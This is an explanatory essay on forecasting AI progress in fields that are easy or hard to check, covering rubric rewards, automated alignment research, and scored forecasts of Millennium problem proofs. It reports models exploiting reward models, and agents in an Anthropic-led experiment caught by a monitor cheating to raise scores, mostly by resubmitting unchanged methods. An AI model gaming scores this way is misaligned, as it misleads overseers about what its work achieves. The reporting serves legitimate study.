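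Ability can also carry over between quite different checkable tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training on 1,700 coding tasks raised a model's scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. One benchmark used software projects lasting several hours, much longer than any training task. The model completed one of 20 before training and five after. This supports forecasts about longer software tasks, but provides little evidence about work without tests.

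AI's improvement at conversation also doesn't tell us much about its progress in research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes tasks that are merely hard to define from tasks that people systematically misjudge. Good writing is hard to define, but people can usually recognise it, so their ratings are useful for training. They may be much worse at telling whether a research programme is on the right track. Physicists, for example, long accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether". A forecaster who treats better conversation as evidence of better research is assuming that people can judge both equally well.

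### Making more work checkable

Developers can also create a checker, for example by writing a rubric, a marking scheme that divides quality into separate questions. For a medical answer, the questions might be whether it mentions a dangerous side effect and whether it tells the patient when to seek help. A model marks each item, and the total becomes the reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies rubric rewards to fields without automatic checks, and cites *Rubrics as Rewards*, earlier work by Gunjal and colleagues.

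Rubrics work best when judging an answer is easier than writing one, but a model may learn to satisfy the rubric without doing good work. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward model. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* called large-scale reinforcement learning without a reliable reward an open challenge. Later reward models may be harder to exploit.

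Formalisation translates informal work into a language that a program can check. Mathematicians do this when they write a theorem in Lean, and programmers do something similar when they turn a customer's request into tests. Wei stresses that such preparation can make a task easier to check. For example, checking an answer to a competition problem takes effort from scratch but almost none with an answer key.

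The ranking of fields can therefore change. One commenter on Hilton's post suggested that some industries could already describe their problems formally, but build and test prototypes instead because that costs less than hiring a mathematician. If proofs became cheap, those industries might change how they work, and their progress could speed up abruptly. Forecasters should watch for new ways to check answers as well as new models. However, a badly chosen test still measures the wrong thing, and formalisation doesn't help anyone decide which theorems are worth proving.

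### Automated alignment researchers

AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes some work that is easy to check and some that is very hard to check. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment by Anthropic and its collaborators on the easily checked part. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. Each already had several benchmarks.

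Five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. Agents had to improve on every benchmark to score well, because closing 80% of the gap on one and 5% on another would give 20%, compared with 42.5% under an ordinary average.

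The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. But the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised only a single benchmark, so they needed benchmarks that tested each failure in several ways.

Twenty-eight alignment researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy results. The comparison is much stronger evidence that agents can search quickly when a score is easy to compute than that they have better ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

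A monitor also found agents cheating to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method.

The experiment leaves out failures that nobody has yet recognised or learned to measure. Without a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. They worry that alignment will therefore progress more slowly than AI capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

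Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, emphasise the final judgement about whether a new system is safe to release. Researchers can't risk a disaster to find out, so they have to infer the system's behaviour from indirect tests and decide how much those tests have in common. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a system is safe, then runs ten tests, each of which would double the odds on its own. The odds become 1,024 to 1 if the tests are independent, but may be little more than 2 to 1 if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption. An agent has no benchmark for checking which figure is closer to the truth.

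Forecasters who predict that "AI will automate alignment research" should specify which part of the research they mean. Agents can already do some of the work of improving a known score, but this is weak evidence about when they will be able to judge whether the score measures the right thing.

### Forecasting a lag

A forecaster can turn these comparisons into a date by starting from a checkable field with a good record. Let d be its doubling time and m the factor by which its horizon must still grow to reach the target level. If the horizon in the harder field is k times shorter, and the harder field improves at a fraction τ of the checkable field's pace, it will reach the same level after

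(d/τ) × log₂(km).

τ is the fraction of the progress that the forecaster expects to carry over. We can use METR's comparison to check the simplest case, where τ is 1. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of 21 to 27 months, which agrees with METR's estimate of about two years for visual computer use.

Suppose the checkable field doubles its horizon every four months and needs three more doublings to reach the target, which will take one year. The harder field starts six doublings behind.

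| Pace in the harder field (τ) | Time to reach the target | Lag behind the checkable field |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 years | 2 years |
| 70% | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 6 years | 5 years |
| 20% | 15 years | 14 years |

Hilton's lag of two to five years matches a pace between 100% and 50% in this example. The 20% row matches the ratio between a four-month doubling time in software and the doubling time in METR's self-driving data. Yin and colleagues measured gains that suggest roughly 45% to 70% for conversation, but these come from a single short training run on a small model, and using them as rates of progress in research would be a guess.

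The forecaster should spread the probability over several rows and allow for the chance that somebody builds a good checker. For example, they might give a 10% chance to a new checker that shortens the wait to two years, 30% to a pace of 100%, 40% to a pace of 50%, and 20% to a pace of 20%. The median is then six years, with a 40% chance of success within three years and a 20% chance that it takes fifteen. Nobody knows τ well enough to justify a narrower range.

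The method needs some measurement from the harder field, even if only a few expert ratings of comparable work, because without it k is a guess too. The forecaster also has to separate slow progress from unmeasured progress, because the fields where answers aren't easy to check also lack long records of scores.

### Two readings of the mathematics results

The results of 2026 could reflect general ability, or ability specific to fields where answers are easy to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky favoured the first explanation after the Riemann proof, calling the hypothesis a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", according to Understanding AI. If the proof required the same planning, judgement and persistence as other difficult work, AI systems should soon do well in fields with no proof checker.

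Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) offers evidence for both readings. It describes AI's mathematical results up to August as either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. The Jacobian counterexample was hard to find but quick to check, which suits a system that can search through many possibilities. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture used algebraic number theory, and experts in that subject had no particular reason to work on the problem. Neither result required an extensive new theory. But according to the essay, nobody explicitly designed these mathematical abilities, which emerged as AI models became more capable in general.

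That last claim is doubtful, since Hilton says AI companies have prioritised mathematics, partly because it is tractable. The essay also came out before the Riemann proof, which may contain more new theory than the summer's results.

Daniel Litt gave a different explanation in an interview with Epoch AI before those results. He thought the main obstacle to AI research in mathematics, as in other fields, was that AI systems could not do tasks that take people months. If he was right, the Riemann proof is evidence of progress on long tasks in general, though Alpöge guided the work for six weeks. Litt also found the models much weaker in number theory and algebraic geometry than in areas where writing code or generating training data was easier. OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced major results in number theory, so at least some of that unevenness has gone.

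Both readings predict the mathematics results, so those results alone can't show which is right. If the Riemann proof was equally likely under either reading, it shouldn't move a forecaster toward one or the other. Results elsewhere are more informative. The two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues support the easy-checking reading, but they came from an older model than the one that produced the Riemann proof. First Proof's October round slightly supports the general-ability reading, because experts graded the proofs and the best system solved nine of ten problems. However, those problems had definite answers and fairly short human proofs.

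A fairer test would give a new model two sets of research questions from one field, matched by how long experts need to answer them. A program would check the answers to one set, and experts would judge the answers to the other without knowing who wrote them. If the model improved greatly on the first set and about as much on the second, forecasters could use a value of τ near 100% for that field. If the experts saw little improvement, even another proof as famous as one of the Riemann Hypothesis would be a poor reason to expect the field to be automated soon.

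## Expert and crowd forecasts and how they scored

Nobody has measured how fast AI will improve at work that no program can check, so forecasters who need an estimate usually ask other people. Organisations have asked AI researchers, professional forecasters, volunteers, traders and mathematicians for such forecasts. Several of the forecasts about mathematics came due in 2025 and 2026.

### Surveys and tournaments

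The research group AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Some gave the year by which an event had a given chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen by a given year. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 for machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are nearly the same event, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

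The choice of respondents also affects forecasts. The newsletter AI Digest ran a survey of 421 people at the start of 2025, which Epoch AI later reviewed. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, 17 years before AI Impacts' date. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

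In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, some 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, and 88 superforecasters first made forecasts alone, according to Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast*. They then debated in teams of 16, where they saw one another's forecasts and voted on the most informative comments, with $1,000 prizes for the best. Each team wrote up its reasoning, read another team's account and updated its forecasts.

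Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. On the AI outcomes that occurred, however, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to a secondary summary, Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

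LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, mostly reports medians, which can hide a lot of disagreement. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave this question 80%. For 2030 he gave 40%, while the median for both experts and superforecasters was about 20%. He isn't more optimistic than the panel about AI in general. When Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of American ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide in 2027, he said 2.2%, while the median expert said 7.3%. He expected regulation and manufacturing to slow the cars down, but a proof doesn't require regulatory approval or manufacturing.

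### Crowd sites and markets

Metaculus collects forecasts from volunteers and publishes roughly the median of their latest answers, giving recent ones more weight. Manifold runs prediction markets with play money. If a share pays 100 units when an event happens and trades at 8, the price implies an 8% chance, and anyone who disagrees can buy or sell.

In January 2025, the forecast probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the middle of that year was 0.8% on Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* and 8% on Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. No AI system did. The tenfold gap may be due more to how markets work than to different beliefs about AI. A trader who was certain of a no could pay 92 units to receive 100 about six months later. Many traders can find a better use for their money,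 so prices for very unlikely events tend to stay too high.

Questions about mathematics often attract so few forecasters that one confident trader can move a market's probability a long way. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had 16 traders. The market probability was 75% for no proof and 20% for a proof by people and AI together.

Forecasts on the same site can also be hard to reconcile. By early 2025, Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* stood at 58%, and its *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* stood at around 40%. If the two answers are independent, they imply a 35% chance that people would solve the next problem without AI before 2028. At the historical rate, the chance of a solution in any three-year period is about 11%. Perhaps forecasters counted AI-assisted proofs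 as human ones, or perhaps different people answered each question and never compared their answers.

### What mathematicians expected

Interviews usually produce reasons instead of probabilities. In late 2024, Epoch AI asked four mathematicians about automating their subject. Richard Borcherds thought AI would almost certainly overtake people at research within a century but not within a year, and settled on "about ten years or so". Terence Tao thought AI was very unlikely to do research unassisted within three to four years. He expected AI to help mathematicians write formal proofs within about five years, and it did so in less than two.

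Tao's later forecasts were also partly right and partly wrong. After AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, he called it "a real milestone" that had come earlier than expected, according to IBM's *The mathematicians teaching AI to reason*. He told Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would soon sweep through thousands of conjectures and settle many, including a few well-known ones. OpenAI's October 2026 release, from roughly 4,000 attempted problems, looks much like what he predicted. But Tao thought standard techniques would probably fail on the most famous problems because dozens of mathematicians had already worked on those problems. He also thought AI might take 20 or 30 years to be able to write a typical paper of the day automatically.

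In March 2026, Tao expected teams of people and AI to dominate mathematics for a lot longer, according to a chapter heading in Patel's interview *Terence Tao*. The Riemann proof came from such a team, so it is consistent with that forecast.

Mathematicians rarely publish forecasts with dates and probabilities, so their errors are easy to forget. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) admits that only two years earlier he and many others had predicted that language models would not give useful answers to mathematical questions. In early May 2026, he still expected to need several slides to persuade mathematicians at his July lecture that the models could sometimes help.

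### The record in mathematics

Some forecasts were too early. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind would have a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within a year to a year and a half, according to Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*. The company had not announced one by mid-2026. OpenAI announced its proof about two months after that deadline, so Hassabis was wrong about his company, but his estimate of when AI would solve the problem was closer than most people's.

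Metaculus forecasters were slightly too optimistic about AI progress on FrontierMath Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematical questions. They gave a 37% chance that two or more of the problems would be officially listed as solved by AI as of 1 May 2026, and the result was one or fewer.

The Riemann Hypothesis was proved much earlier than most people had forecast. Thezvi reports that the Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s as late as July and was still 2035 just before the proof. He notes that many forecasters don't keep their answers up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

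Accounts of Tao's mid-October forecast differ. Thezvi quotes him as saying that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, "maybe 2050", and Understanding AI says he speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports him saying that nobody could expect a solution before 2050. The wording affects how to judge his forecast, because a best guess of 2050 allows some chance of a proof in 2026, while "not before 2050" allows almost none.

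The table also includes the dates traders gave in July 2025 in Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*.

| Date | Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters, experts | AI reaches olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3%, 8.6% | Yes, July 2025 |
| Start of 2025 | AI Digest survey, median | Best FrontierMath score at end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
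| January 2025 | Metaculus | AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 0.8% | No |
| January 2025 | Manifold | AI solves one by June 2025 | 8% | No |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | Google DeepMind solves Navier–Stokes | Within 12 to 18 months | No |
| July 2025 | Manifold | AI solves a Millennium problem in 2025–2029 | 31% | Proofs exist, formal acceptance outstanding |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts, median | AI solves or substantially helps to solve one by 2030, 2040 | 20%, 60% | Open |
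| August–September 2025 | Mayland | The same | 40%, 80% | Open |
| February 2026 | Manifold | No peer-reviewed Riemann proof by 2028 | 75% | Open, Lean proof exists |
| Before May 2026 | Metaculus | AI solves two or more of Epoch's open problems by 1 May | 37% | No |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | AI alone solves a Millennium problem, with journal publication | Median December 2035 | Open |
| 2026 | Superforecasters, reported by Understanding AI | A further Millennium problem falls by the end of 2026 | 10% | Lean proof of Riemann, November |
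| October 2026 | Tao | AI-assisted Riemann proof | Maybe 2050 | Lean proof, November |
| November 2026 | Metaculus, reported by thezvi | Riemann proof | 2035 | Lean proof, November |

The crowd was much better at predicting what mathematicians would find than when they would find it. The Metaculus question *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* stood at 92%, conditional on a proof or disproof by 2100.

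### Scoring a few of them

On the Brier scale, where lower is better, the forecasts of 0.8% and 8% for mid-2025 score 0.00006 and 0.006. Both scores are excellent, but anyone who assumed AI would never solve a Millennium problem would have scored a perfect 0.

If the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis counts as a solution, the superforecasters' 10% forecast for 2026 scores 0.81. That is a poor score, but better than the 0.93 a forecaster would have received by using the 3.7% a year that the historical rate implied before the autumn.

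The LEAP question about 2030 is still open. If the answer is yes, Mayland's 40% will score 0.36 and the median of 20% will score 0.64. If it is no, Mayland will score 0.16 and the median 0.04. Mayland has the better expected score if the true chance of a yes is above 30%, which it probably is now that two proofs exist. However, the Clay Institute's rules on publication and waiting could still lead to a no.

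Bets are harder to score because the odds show only a limit on each person's belief. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would appear by the end of 2026. Litt lost, but his side of the bet made sense for anyone who put the chance below 50%, whether at 40% or 0.1%. Thezvi says Litt could easily have hedged the bet. If a market had offered shares in a proof at ten cents on the dollar, $20 would have covered the whole loss. Litt's longer bet with Tamay Besiroglu, about AI-written papers, is more informative because its three-to-one odds suggest he put his chance of losing below 25% when he made it.

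### What one surprise can show

Events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Suppose someone gives 10% to each of ten events and one of them happens. The total Brier score is 0.81 + 9 × 0.01, or 0.90. Someone who gives 50% to every event scores 2.50, which is worse, despite doing much better on the one event that happened, which is the one people remember.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, across many forecasts, events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time. Checking this takes many questions. With 20 independent events at 10%, we would expect two to happen, but there is a 4% chance that five or more will. Forecasts about AI are far from independent, since a single strong model can settle several questions in the same month, so five surprises might be equivalent to only one or two independent ones.

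One surprise is still some evidence of poor calibration. Suppose a reader thought it 80% likely that the superforecasters were well calibrated, and 20% likely that events they gave a 10% chance really happened half the time. After the Riemann proof, the reader should lower the chance that they were well calibrated from 80% to 44%. That is a large drop, but it is far from enough to show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated.

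A single event reveals more about a forecaster when the forecast is more extreme. Thezvi shows a case in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If the reader again starts out 80% confident that Claude is well calibrated, and the alternative is that events Claude puts at 0.05% happen 10% of the time, a proof within the window would lower that confidence to about 2%.

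The Brier score differs little between Claude's forecast of 0.05%, which scores 0.999, and the superforecasters' 10%, which scores 0.81. The logarithmic score, −ln p for an event that happens, separates them much more, at 7.6 for Claude and 2.3 for the superforecasters. It is better suited to forecasters who expect to give many very small probabilities.

Judging a date forecast by its median alone can also make it look worse than it was, because the median doesn't show how widely the forecast was spread. Metaculus forecasters gave a median of December 2035 for an AI system that solves a Millennium problem on its own, which seems far from the events of 2026. But they also gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030.

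Readers mostly hear about forecasts that failed badly or succeeded strikingly. In July 2026, someone posting as Myk wrote a short story in which the Riemann Hypothesis is solved on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean groups certified the proof. In the story, a proof that P equals NP follows in January and Gödel's theorem collapses in February. People write so many stories about AI that one was likely to come near the right date by luck.

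### Epoch's review of 2025

AI Digest's survey is a fairer test than any single proof because people answered many questions with the same deadline. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's review. Some respondents also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column gives the share of these ranges that contained it.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
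|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
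| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was fairly close. The Cybench result was 20 points above the median forecast. The OSWorld forecast looked more accurate at first, when Epoch used a result of 66.3%, which it later raised to 72.6%.

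The forecasters' success on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median from after it was around 10% too high. These errors offset each other, so the combined forecast was very accurate.

The review's author had himself expected a FrontierMath score clearly above 50%, and thought even 75% was reasonable, because three-quarters of the problems were labeled undergraduate or graduate level. He now thinks he relied too much on these labels, which matched poorly with how hard the problems were for AI systems, and reacted too strongly to o3. The starting point of 24%, which OpenAI had measured itself, was also inflated. In Epoch's own tests, o3 scored at most about 19%.

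The author was puzzled that scores on SWE-bench Verified had stopped near 80%, and assumed that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's February 2026 audit found a higher share, so respondents may have predicted ability well but overlooked how much faulty problems lowered the highest achievable score.

On average, respondents' 80% intervals for the five benchmarks contained the result 81% of the time. This is limited evidence of good calibration because everyone was predicting the same five results, so an unexpected jump on one benchmark would have made over a hundred intervals miss at once. Also, only about 40% of the respondents to each benchmark question gave a valid interval, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

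The largest miss was on revenue. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion from August 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic were at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the old figure. The same growth from the newer figure would have given about $22 billion. In proportional terms, the old figure explains nearly half of the error, and faster growth than respondents expected explains the rest.

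Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, giving the medians an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped its persuasion category during the year, so a fourth question, about that rating, could not be scored.

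People in this survey had expected faster progress than almost anyone else, which helps explain why they did well in a fast year. LEAP's experts did worse on a similar question in late 2025. Their median forecast for the best 2026 score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, was 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each but three different problems between them, so the jump in ability was smaller than the scores suggest. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached the median forecast for 2030 several years early.

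### Why forecasts missed

Forecasters often judge how hard a task will be for AI by how hard people find it. To guard against this, Mayland did a pre-mortem before settling on his numbers, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. One of his answers was that he had overestimated how hard the problems were for AI, and he thought he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it. Tao's argument about famous problems also reasons from human difficulty, though more carefully. Mathematicians' failed attempts show that the usual techniques don't work when people apply them, but they are weaker evidence about a system that can combine techniques from many fields.

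A question's detailed rules can lower forecasts or lead people to answer the wrong question. Mayland suspected that the Clay Institute's two-year rule had lowered LEAP's medians. If he is right, the 20% for 2030 understates what the panel believed about AI and mathematics by an unknown amount. In AI Digest's survey, OpenAI's rating for weapons would rise if a model either helped experts develop a new kind of threat or gave people with basic training meaningful help with a known one. Many respondents argued that helping experts develop a new threat was difficult, which seems to have been right, but meaningful help with a known threat was enough.

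Large panels also contain fewer independent opinions than their size suggests. If n people's errors all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 339 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 3.3. Nobody has measured the correlation in LEAP, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave much the same forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a significant difference, when about 20 would do so by chance. Having several professions on the panel therefore did little to protect it from a shared mistake.

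Much of the best evidence was inside AI companies. OpenAI set its agents to work on the Millennium problems on 1 September 2026 and announced a proof a week later, so even a well-informed outsider in August would have had little evidence to use. Outsiders must rely on public hints, such as Hassabis's statement, which influenced Mayland's forecast more than anything else. Mayland was surprised that other panellists had not given it more weight, but thought some of them might not have seen it.

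Forecasters can also misjudge what companies will disclose. Many respondents expected companies to withhold high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, because good results would bring more scrutiny. Companies published them anyway, which Epoch gives as one reason the median forecast was low.

Forecasters can also overcorrect after a surprise. Before the Riemann proof, a real-money market implied a 5% chance that somebody would settle whether P equals NP before 2028. A week later the implied chance was above 50%. Thezvi thinks 5% was too low and calls the new price an overreaction. A rough calculation supports him. If mathematicians and AI kept up 2026's pace of two Millennium problems a year, they would solve about two of the remaining four before 2028. If all four were equally difficult, P versus NP would then have a roughly 50% chance of being settled. But it is widely thought to be harder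 than most of the others, so its chance should be lower.

A slower forecast can look too cautious within weeks. In September 2026 the Russian mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky predicted that most or all of the five Millennium Prize problems left after Navier–Stokes would be solved within five to ten years, and one was solved that November. According to RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»*, he admitted that he was probably guessing wildly and joked that he would drink champagne to his mistake if all five were solved by New Year.

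### AI forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. In autumn 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute updated ForecastBench, which scores language models on questions about real events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two.

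By October 2025, language models outperformed the median member of the public on ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. One reader objected that this compares a single model's forecast with the median of a group. Individual errors partly cancel in a median, so the typical superforecaster probably scores worse than 0.081. A fairer test would compare one model with one person, or the median of many models with the median of many people.

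AI systems also compete with people in the Metaculus Cup. The last two columns show where one of the leading AI entrants would have ranked.

| Season | Among all human entrants | Among people who answered over 75% of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The systems ranked in the top 7% of all entrants each time, but in the lower half of regular participants.

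A stronger claim for 2026 comes from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, in which Scott Alexander describes meeting the founder of a start-up whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes the founders he met, and their returns may well be real, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to tell him about it. Trading profits can also come from reacting quickly to news or finding neglected markets, which are different skills from judging where a field will be in ten years.

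Good Judgment says that superforecasters still led on ForecastBench in March 2026, though the company sells their predictions and so has an interest in the result. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI forecasters match skilled human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within weeks or months. Whether they have surpassed the best human forecasters is still disputed.

Much less is known about how well AI models forecast distant events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Waiting for the rest is of limited help, because a five-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2031, when nobody will still be using the model that made it. Researchers could instead ask a current model about events after its training data ends, but that covers only a year or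 two, and they would have to be sure that no later information had leaked in.

Claude's forecast for the Riemann Hypothesis is one of the few recorded AI forecasts of a rare event. Claude gave a probability of 0.05%, close to the 0.07% or so that the historical human rate implies for 40 days. It therefore made much the same mistake as a person who relied on the old base rate, but stated it with far more confidence. On review, Claude decided that its biggest error had been to ignore why someone would ask. A user who suddenly wants the odds of a 167-year-old problem being resolved within 40 days may be asking because of recent news.

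Organisers cannot score an AI forecaster against outcomes on questions that will never resolve. They could score models against one another, as they do with groups of people, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, as the two models that checked suspicious Lean statements did. If two AI forecasters agreed on whether AI will deepen our understanding of the primes, that would therefore be weak evidence that either is right.
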